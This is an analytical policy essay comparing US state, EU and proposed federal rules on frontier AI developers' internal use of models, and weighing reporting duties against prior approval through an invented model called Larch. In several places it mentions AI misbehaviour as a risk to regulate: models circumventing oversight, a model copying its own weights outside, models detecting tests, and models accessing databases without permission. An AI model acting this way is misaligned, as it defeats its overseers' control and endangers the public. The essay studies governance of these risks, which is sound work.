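SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground lets employees report internal use that is dangerous but legal, which is important because the statute bans so little.

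The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed Larch's missing logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. But this part of the law defines an incident slightly more broadly, to include stolen weights that lead only to property damage.

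Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, give monthly updates to anyone who raises one, and share the concerns with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that their warning contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to file a required document, fails to report an incident, misleads the public or the state about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Misleading statements are exempt if made reasonably and in good faith. The act does not let the attorney general ask a court to stop a company from using a model. It preserves remedies under other laws, so a court order is conceivable, but a state lawyer would have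 to base the request on laws not written with frontier models in mind.

### New York can add to its requirements

From January 2027, New York's amended law will require the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The wording differs slightly, since a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. A regulator might use that phrase to challenge an evasive framework, but it does not make a poor safety practice illegal.

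The larger difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will run the system and receive the filings. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets this office write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this power broad. The office could plausibly specify what an internal-use summary must contain, which California's statute leaves open. A rule that made developers wait for approval would be much harder to defend as an additional reporting requirement.

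New York's office also has more say over the summaries. A developer needs the office's agreement to submit them on a schedule other than every three months. The office can pass summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred.

In New York, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, whether for internal use or for sale, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the act gives the office no grounds to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs, a trivial sum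 for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

The amended act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York depend on the state's general employment law for protection. The office therefore has one fewer way to learn what a summary left out.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's yearly independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including the audit, start a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

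Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers do not need a framework until 2028. The duty to send internal-use summaries has no delayed date, so it seems to begin in 2027. For a year, Illinois could receive summaries of risk assessments from a company that has no framework under Illinois law, though in practice the company will already have one for California.

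From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published, but the company can insist that the auditor read them on company premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail.

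The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the law, including the framework, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. Suppose Larch's developer promised to test every model for hacking ability before 200 people could use it. The auditor could compare the test dates with the access records and check whether the summary sent to the state matched the results. That would catch a company that ignored its own plan or misled the state. The auditor recommends ways to comply better, but has no duty to say whether the tests were any good or whether the company should have let Larch edit its successor's training code.

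Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state agency and the attorney general can ask for access, but the access clause lets the company keep its redactions in what it shows them. A separate clause exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public disclosure, so the drafters evidently expected officials to see some. The act does not clearly say how officials would get unredacted copies.

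Otherwise, the Illinois law is similar to California's and New York's. The state's emergency management agency receives the summaries, and an alternative schedule appears to need the agency's agreement, as in New York. Incident reports go to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. As in California, the provision for forwarding documents mentions incident reports but not summaries. The penalties are the same as New York's.

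California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting. Illinois can accept it in place of its entire act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

### The European Union's rules for models on the market

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

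The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Companies plan the computing for a large training run in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. A provider can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission keeps a public list of models with systemic risk.

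Article 55 of the Act requires a provider to evaluate the model, protect it against theft, report serious incidents, and assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, sale or use. Because the article mentions development, these duties apply before the model has any customers. They go further than the US state laws, which never directly order a company to reduce a risk.

Most providers show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signatory must finish its safety framework within four weeks of its first notification and give the Commission an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it. During development, it must run lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as when it reaches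 a certain stage of training or widens access.

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory also sends the Commission a model report with its risk assessment and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. This gives the Commission some detail about internal use, but usually only shortly before the model goes on the market. California's summary may be much less detailed, but the state can receive it while a model is still internal.

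The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for certain other harms. The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights to the outside, even if no one is injured. The Code is therefore much stricter on stolen weights than any of the three states.

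### How far the AI Act reaches a model that is never sold

The articles of the Act suggest a narrow scope. They impose the duties for models on companies that place them on the market, and they exclude research, testing and development before then. On this reading, a company that never sold Larch would have no duties for it.

Recital 97, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the articles, complicates this. It exempts a company's own model when used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that an internal model that is essential to a product could count as being on the market. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and then repeats the exclusion for research before release.

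These sentences are hard to reconcile, and they leave room for Andrš's argument that the Act can bind a company that sells nothing. The argument is strongest for a model that does part of the work of a commercial service, for example by screening customers' requests to a chatbot sold in Europe. It is weaker if Larch only runs experiments on the next generation of models, because the developer would call that research, and a recital cannot override an article. It is also weaker if American staff use the model on American servers, since that use has little obvious connection to the EU market.

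A model that the company sells later is an easier case. Its months of internal use are part of its development, and the company will have to account for the risks of that period. But if the company abandons the model or keeps it permanently in-house, it may never have to account for those risks.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to comply with the Act. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to mitigate the risk. It can also order a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

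Ordering a model off the market would not stop a company's own staff from using it. The power to require mitigation is more useful, because the Commission could try to use it to make a provider limit what a model may do inside the company. That would probably work only if the company also sells the model in Europe. The Commission most likely has no power over a model that never leaves a US company, unless a court accepts a broad reading of recital 97.

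### The main bill in the US House

The leading House proposal in 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page draft that he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released in June and then split into 11 bills.

The June draft largely repeated the state laws on internal use. Roll Call (2026) reported that large developers' public frameworks would have to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The draft's audit rules were stricter than Illinois's. Outside verifiers, licensed through a federal centre for AI standards, would check each large developer twice a year, and Roll Call noted that they would also judge whether the developer's framework was adequate.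 Such an auditor could tell Larch's developer that its tests were too weak.

The July bill kept outside verification, risk plans and incident reports, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a term absent from the state laws, which suggests that its drafters wanted to measure developers against something other than their own promises.

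According to PolicyRisk, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, while a final one would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. None of the three state laws grants a similar power. In exchange, the bill would bar states from creating their own substantive duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

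In mid-September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress might combine the package into one bill for a vote in December. Tam's review that November found no federal bill of this kind had become law. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends on 3 January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. The proposal has a Democratic champion in Trahan, but the new majority could well change its terms.

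### The laws compared

The table covers laws already adopted, including duties that start in 2027 or 2028. The EU rows apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and their deadlines for frameworks, model reports and incidents come from the Code of Practice.

| Law | What the developer files | Who sees it | Deadline | What the authority may do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Safety framework that covers internal use | The public, with redactions | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | Seek a fine if the developer breaks its own framework |
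| California SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Emergency office staff with a need to know | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Seek a fine of up to $1 million for a missing or misleading summary; no express power to forward it |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | Emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger to life | Review it and forward it to other officials; seek a fine for failure to report |
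| New York RAISE Act | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Authorised staff of the new office; other government bodies at its discretion | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Forward it; write further reporting rules; seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident report | The new office | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | The same as for summaries |
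| Illinois SB 315 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Emergency agency and attorney general's staff with a need to know | Every three months, or another schedule with the agency's agreement | Seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million; no express power to forward it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident report | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Review it and forward it to other officials; seek a fine for failure to report |
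| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit of compliance | The public and the state, with redactions | Yearly from 2028; published within 30 days of receipt | Use the findings to seek a fine for violations |
| EU AI Act | Notification of a model with systemic risk | The Commission, which publishes a list of such models | Two weeks from reaching the threshold or knowing the model will reach it | Demand information; evaluate the model |
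| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety framework and model report | The Commission | Framework within four weeks of first notification; model report before sale | Require mitigation; restrict or withdraw the model from the market; fine up to 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident report | The Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Investigate, then use the same powers |

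## The case for reporting without approval

The best argument for reporting alone is that it can serve as the first stage of regulation. Regulators do not yet know which internal practices keep a frontier model safe, and developers hold most of the relevant evidence. Binding rules written now would probably require some of the wrong things, and laws are slow to change. Reports would provide the missing evidence, so governments should require reports first and decide on limits later. Not all the writers who supply these premises accept the conclusion, and several want more than reports.

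### The evidence dilemma

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) takes the term "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits, it may find that capabilities have jumped and that it is too late to reduce the risk. The California report proposes shortening the wait with policies that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting.

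In June 2025, some experts thought that risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months. Testing methods were improvised, and models could often detect when they were being tested, so a reassuring result might be weak evidence of safety.

In November 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still described the same dilemma, but wrote that previously hypothetical risks had now been documented. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and had accessed outside databases without permission. Regulators now have much less reason to doubt that internal use can be dangerous, and the remaining doubt is mostly about which safeguards work.

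METR pointed out that governments already require people who work with dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology to take strong security measures long before deployment. Ignorance is therefore a weak reason to delay rules on guarding model weights, though it is a much better reason to delay a rule on how closely a company must monitor Larch, the invented model, before letting it edit its successor's training code.

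### What developers know, and who checks it

The second premise is hard to dispute. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on what they told the public. The developers averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for the measures taken against those risks. Outsiders know even less about models that only staff can use.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the public will have to rely on developers to learn about risks for the foreseeable future, even with strict regulation and many more auditors. They call this reliance disturbing. They also warn against laws whose duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous property in a model, because such laws reward developers for not looking for dangerous properties.

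That warning also applies to approval. If a worrying test result would delay 200 researchers' access to Larch, the company has a reason to test less rigorously. A reporting law creates a weaker version of the same incentive, since a developer in California can avoid an unfavorable risk summary by skipping the assessment.

The California Report responds to this dependence with "trust but verify", in which developers design the safeguards and outsiders check their claims. To justify the checks, Bommasani and colleagues cite the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The group does not claim that AI companies have the same motives, but it concludes that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent parties must test the companies' claims.

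With the outside audits gone from SB 53, that test depends largely on state officials, and on employees willing to contradict their employer.

### Why a standard written now might be wrong

Supporters of SB 1047 meant its computing threshold as a rough proxy for the next generation of powerful models. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which got much of its improvement from a new kind of training and from using more computing power when answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

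Counting the operations used to train a model is also getting harder. It is unclear whether the total should include the computing that generates synthetic training data, or the computing wasted when a training run fails and restarts. Automated AI research raises another problem. Suppose a company's model discovers a far more efficient design, and the company uses it to train a powerful successor with fewer operations than the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor should still count because of the model that produced its design.

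These examples show how quickly a technical rule can go out of date. Reporting laws have this problem too, since SB 53 uses the same threshold. But when a reporting law covers a harmless model, the company only does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas an approval law would also stop it from using the model until it got approval. When either kind of law misses a dangerous model, people outside the company may never hear of it.

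Defenders also worry that early mistakes last. Bommasani and colleagues cite the internet. Its designers built the first protocols for a small, trusted community, and the resulting security weaknesses persisted after the network opened to everyone. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that compromised between 5% and 10% of connected machines within a day.

This history is weak support for waiting, because the lasting mistake was leaving security out at the beginning. The California group itself concludes that opportunities to build in safety do not stay open indefinitely. Its remarks on building codes fit the argument better. Those codes are extremely prescriptive and they work, but engineers and officials arrived at them through much trial and error.

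### Regulating the company instead of each model

Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, proposed getting around the threshold problem by applying a law based on a company's own characteristics, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The law's duties would then cover the company's risky activities as a whole.

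They compare AI with medicines and banking. A drug usually does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can judge each product. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Frontier AI is like banking in this respect, especially when a company uses its own models to build and monitor other models.

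Several of their examples concern internal use. A company might fail to prevent the theft of an algorithmic secret, which no rule about models covers. It might use a model to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the other systems involved. Or it might own a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them. Each could pass its own review, but connecting them would be dangerous.

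The Larch example shows the practical appeal of reporting. An authority that approves models one at a time must keep deciding whether Larch is still the model it approved in week three. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys. It might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever the company calls the result. The quarterly summaries under California's SB 53 resemble the first duty, but the law has no equivalent of the second.

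They consider two objections. The first is that a company might split itself into smaller firms to stay under the spending limit. But courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and with only five to ten US companies near the frontier, a split would be obvious. The second objection, which worries them more, is that a law aimed at the largest developers would not cover the many smaller ones if dangerous capabilities spread to them. They admit they have no good answer to this.

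The proposal is only partly an argument against approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard transparency as the minimum and leave open how far a government should go beyond it. The strictest system they consider is the one for nuclear power stations, which has operating licences and continuous inspection. Their reasoning undermines the case for requiring separate permission for every model, but a government could still license Larch's developer as a company, based on its security and monitoring, and let it decide which models its staff use.

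### Ball's objection to licensing

Ball made a broader case against licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, published in April 2026 after Anthropic announced Mythos. He doubted that a single body like the Food and Drug Administration could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology, and he expected both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the licensing body. He also thought giving one authority a veto over something so fundamental would concentrate too much power.

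His alternative was stronger than California's law. He wanted a national transparency standard, federal testing for national-security risks, and a network of private organisations that would inspect the largest developers and check whether their safeguards matched their claims. He named METR as an early example of such an organisation.

The objection about breadth is somewhat weaker when the licence covers only internal use. An authority would deal with a handful of companies and a shorter list of dangers, mainly theft, misuse by staff, and models that evade control. It would not have to judge how a model might affect every hospital, school or bank that bought it. But the objection about power gets stronger, because an authority that could refuse internal use could stop a company's research before anyone outside knew about it.

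In June 2026 Ball also argued, in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that developers can only learn what good safety looks like from large-scale real-world use, since nobody can work it out by thought alone. He was writing about public releases, and he believed federal control over them had become de facto licensing. Internal use gives a company some of this experience, but a few thousand employees will not try everything that millions of customers would.

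In the same essay, Ball says bad outcomes are much more likely if only a few already powerful groups have the best AI. A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff is such a group. His fear of concentrated power is therefore a reason both to limit the licensing authority and to watch the developer closely.

Two prominent contributors to the case for reporting now work for companies that would not need approval under a reporting rule. Ball was identified in his April article as a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, but he has since joined OpenAI, and his June essay opened with a disclaimer that it did not represent the company's views. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie one, has moved to Anthropic, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Neither move makes their arguments wrong, and Ball published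 his objection to licensing before the OpenAI disclaimer appeared.

### How a report can change what a company does

Even if reporting is only the first stage, it has to reduce some risk before the next stage begins. Its defenders count on several pressures that work without an official's order.

State law now requires a company to follow its own safety framework, which makes the framework a binding written commitment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The main benefit of such laws would therefore be to prevent companies from abandoning what they already do.

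That danger is real, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that all three leading developers walked back or worked around their own safety commitments over two years. ARI cites this record to argue for binding federal standards. The record does support giving promises legal force, but the state laws enforce only the current version of a company's framework, which the company can rewrite.

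Liability for false statements is another pressure, and the tobacco industry shows that it can be strong but slow. In 1954 cigarette manufacturers were paying for public statements that stressed doubt about the dangers of smoking, while research they funded privately confirmed those dangers. Much of the truth emerged only through lawsuits, after decades of deaths. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to a settlement costing an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. By comparison, California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that has to file a risk summary.

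Companies may fear private lawsuits more than the fine. Bommasani and colleagues argue that published and independently verified safety information would protect careful developers in court and expose careless ones. That argument applies better to the public frameworks than to the confidential summaries, which an injured person would probably never see without a court's help.

Whistleblowers make a false report riskier. A manager who leaves Larch's missing logs out of a summary has to consider that anyone who knows about them might report the omission. METR asked for much stronger whistleblower protections so that the public could be confident that companies were following their stated policies. This mechanism is plausible, but the tobacco case supports it only indirectly, by showing how long damaging research can stay inside a company.

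The remaining pressure on developers comes from comparison with their rivals. The 2024 transparency index shows that outsiders can rank developers when they have public information, but only officials can compare the summaries of internal use. If four companies keep continuous logs and a fifth does not, an official who sees this at least knows to ask the fifth about its logging.

The evidence from other industries is weaker than defenders of reporting need. Bommasani and colleagues admit that the effects of transparency are diffuse and often hard to measure, and their case studies do not measure how a disclosure rule changed companies' conduct. The clearest example of a disclosure rule is the health warning that US law required on cigarette packs from 1966. Tobacco companies successfully lobbied for a single mild line, and the California group believes a stronger warning would have reduced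 smoking more.

Most of their success stories involve requirements other than reporting. Pesticide regulators evaluate toxicity studies and register products, building codes specify the height of stairs, and federal law made carmakers fit seat belts, which the US road safety agency estimates save over 8,900 lives a year. These histories support making companies disclose what they know, but they give much less support to requiring only disclosure.

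### What developers proposed in 2026

By August 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, as ARI (2026) noted. All three go beyond the state laws in some way.

OpenAI came closest to reporting without approval. Its June blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

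Under a separate system, outside organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess internal use. OpenAI listed "highly capable internal deployments" among the first priorities for these assessments, along with model security, internal monitoring and progress towards AI that improves itself. The assessors would give their findings to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether more safeguards were needed. The blueprint would also require companies to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. Its incident reports, however, would cover "deployed models", which may exclude some incidents with models that only staff use.

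Ball welcomed the plan. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* as saying that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the process from turning into a licensing regime.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, was more sceptical in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup* (2026). It pointed out that no agreed methods existed for measuring loss of control or self-improvement, and that there were no certified assessors. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode the state laws first, the state duties could disappear years before the federal assessments worked. The institute suggested that with roughly five frontier companies to examine, government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry.

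In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourned. The company's requests included incident reporting, independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic no longer defends reporting alone, although a year earlier it had praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than technical mandates. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes moving from transparency and independent evaluation to giving government the power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

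Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws a comparison with aircraft, which must pass technical inspections before they ship, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Checking a model just before release would come after months of internal use. But the proposed tests would cover automated AI research, a danger that arises mainly inside the company, and a separate draft bill from Anthropic would let a judge halt a model's use as well as its release.

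Google proposed an industry body under federal oversight. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, says the body could set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify voluntary independent audits. Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, compare it to FINRA, the organisation through which the US securities industry regulates brokers. Such a body could write standards for internal use and revise them faster than a legislature could, but a company could avoid being audited by declining.

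### Whether there is time to act on the evidence

The weakest premise is that governments will have time to learn from reports before serious harm occurs. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the state's first public report on incidents is due in January 2027. Turning evidence into new duties will take longer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the attorney general's rule-making power was removed from the bill, and that the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the legislature instead. The legislature would then have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it.

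Ball's own view of the technology makes this delay look worse. In June 2026 he wrote that a federal safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. If so, a risk summary filed in June could also be out of date by September, and a law based on it might arrive several generations of models too late. Faster change in AI therefore weakens the case for gathering evidence at the pace of a legislature as well as the case for fixed standards.

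OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives the defenders' reply, which is that governments should adopt the safeguards most people already agree on, learn from experience, and strengthen the rules repeatedly as capabilities grow. OpenAI cites its own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing, as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger security standards. The incident led to concrete proposals within months.

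Defenders can also point out that approval has the same problem. An authority asked in week three whether 200 researchers may use Larch needs reliable tests and expert staff immediately. Without them, it must either refuse or trust the developer. A few years of reports could train the officials and improve the tests that any stricter system would need. This is a good reason not to require approval everywhere immediately, but it does not show that there is time to wait a few years.

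The reply works best for dangers that first appear as small failures, and badly for irreversible ones such as the theft of Larch's weights, which could not be undone by revising the law.

It also requires an institution that can change the rules quickly. That is more plausible in New York than in California, because New York's new office can add reporting rules without another statute. But even in New York, limiting what a developer may do with its own model would almost certainly need a new law.

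## The case for approval before internal use

Advocates of approval argue that internal use can cause permanent damage before an official has read any reports. Part of that damage falls on outsiders, while the developer keeps most of the gains, so they conclude that the developer should need someone else's consent before the use begins. These premises hold up fairly well, but the conclusion also depends on a reviewer being able to recognise a dangerous use in advance, which is much less certain.

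### Why the developer should not decide alone

Theft of a model's weights is the clearest permanent harm. *Certified Safe* (2024), a design for a US approval system, notes that a thief with the weights is in practically the same position as the company that trained the model, without having paid for the training. Copies also spread fast. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Meta's model LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights, and within a week people had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

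Most internal use carries no comparable risk. If Larch, the invented model, writes faulty code, an engineer can usually fix it. The risk of permanent harm is a good reason for strict rules on guarding the weights of every frontier model, but it justifies requiring approval for particular uses only where a model could do something equally permanent, such as helping an employee make a biological weapon or copying itself to outside servers.

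Reports arrive too late to prevent harms of this kind. California's reporting deadlines are days or months long, but OpenAI's own monitoring is much faster. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These time limits suggest that OpenAI thinks serious harm could happen within a day.

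A fast official response can still come too late, as it did with a new liquid medicine in the US in 1937. The drug maker S.E. Massengill had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and it contained a poison used as antifreeze. Doctors reported deaths about a month after the company shipped it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists. More than 100 people had died by the time they recovered the last of it. A year later Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The disaster is an argument for approval before sale, since nobody outside the company would have died if the medicine had stayed in the laboratory. But inspectors could collect the bottles, and nobody could do the same with copied model weights.

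*Certified Safe* argues that developers collect most of the benefits of frontier AI while the risks are spread across the population, and it cites a newspaper report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests before a launch. But developers also lose from a theft or a scandal, and they sometimes hold back. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. A company that holds back while rivals keep going risks falling behind, so even a careful company may prefer a rule that binds them all.

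The weakest part of the case is the assumption that a reviewer could spot the danger beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff a model trained to work on long tasks, and that the model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. An official who had seen only the original test results would probably have approved the model.

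OpenAI concluded that the experience supported putting models into use step by step. Approval can work this way too, if the authority lets a small group start and requires the results before more people get access. An authority that decided only once, before any use, would have missed these failures.

### Two designs for a licence

Anderljung and colleagues wrote the most detailed early proposal. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. The proposal described two licences, one of which was a deployment licence. A developer would need it to release a model widely, and would keep it by showing compliance with a set of safety standards. A deployment licence alone would not cover Larch, which nobody outside the company can use.

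A development licence would fill the gap. Besides the risk of early theft, the group pointed out that internal use blurs the line between developing and deploying a model, and that a company may use some models only to produce inventions that it sells in another form. To get the licence, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. If a model posed severe risks that no safeguard could reliably control, the developer should consider deleting it, and might need a regulator's approval even to continue experimenting.

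The group did not think the models of 2023 justified all this. It would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, and only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. It also warned that regulation could slow safety research. That is a particular problem with requiring approval for internal use, because a company's safety researchers are among the first who need a new model. An authority could reduce the delay by letting them start work earlier under tight security. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured computing environments ahead of other projects.

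*Certified Safe* turns the general idea into a procedure, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. Long before week one, Larch's developer would report to an imaginary Federal AI Administration how much computing power it planned to use. Larch would enter the process if that amount exceeded 10^26 operations, the threshold that the US state laws later adopted. The agency could also include a slightly smaller model or one with an unusual design.

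The developer would then apply for permission to train. Its application would describe the model, its data and its intended use, set out a training schedule, and show that the data centre was secure. The application would also include predictions of what Larch could do at several points during training. A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts would examine these predictions especially closely, because they determine how much security the training run needs.

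During training, the developer would test saved versions of Larch against the predictions. If Larch matched the best existing models a third of the way through and still had a lot of improvement ahead, the board could halt the run. Meanwhile the agency would list the requirements for Larch's intended use, and the developer would plan an experiment or argument to satisfy each one.

The developer would carry out that plan once training ended. The agency would have full access to the model, repeat a sample of the experiments and perhaps run some tests the developer had never seen. Larch's thirty testers would work at this stage. Testing would be separated from use by the agreed plan, because staff could test the model under it but any other use would have to wait for the board's approval.

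If the board was satisfied, it would issue a document stating where and how the company could deploy Larch. Any other deployment would be illegal. Under this design, models that only trusted employees will use could face fewer requirements on matters such as bias. The document might allow 200 researchers to write code with Larch but forbid Larch from changing the training code for its successor. The company would then need a new decision before widening access in week eight.

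The permission would not need regular renewal, because new models replace old ones quickly. The agency would rely on inspections, incident reports and repeated tests of the model's capabilities. The developer would have to tell the agency before adjusting the model to fix a safety problem, but could usually keep using it while the agency checked the change.

Much of the planning happens during training, so approval might add less delay than it seems. It would still have to be much faster than drug review. FDA experts take 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug, far longer than the head start Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview. The delay and political abuse caused by faster government reviews of AI models are a separate matter.

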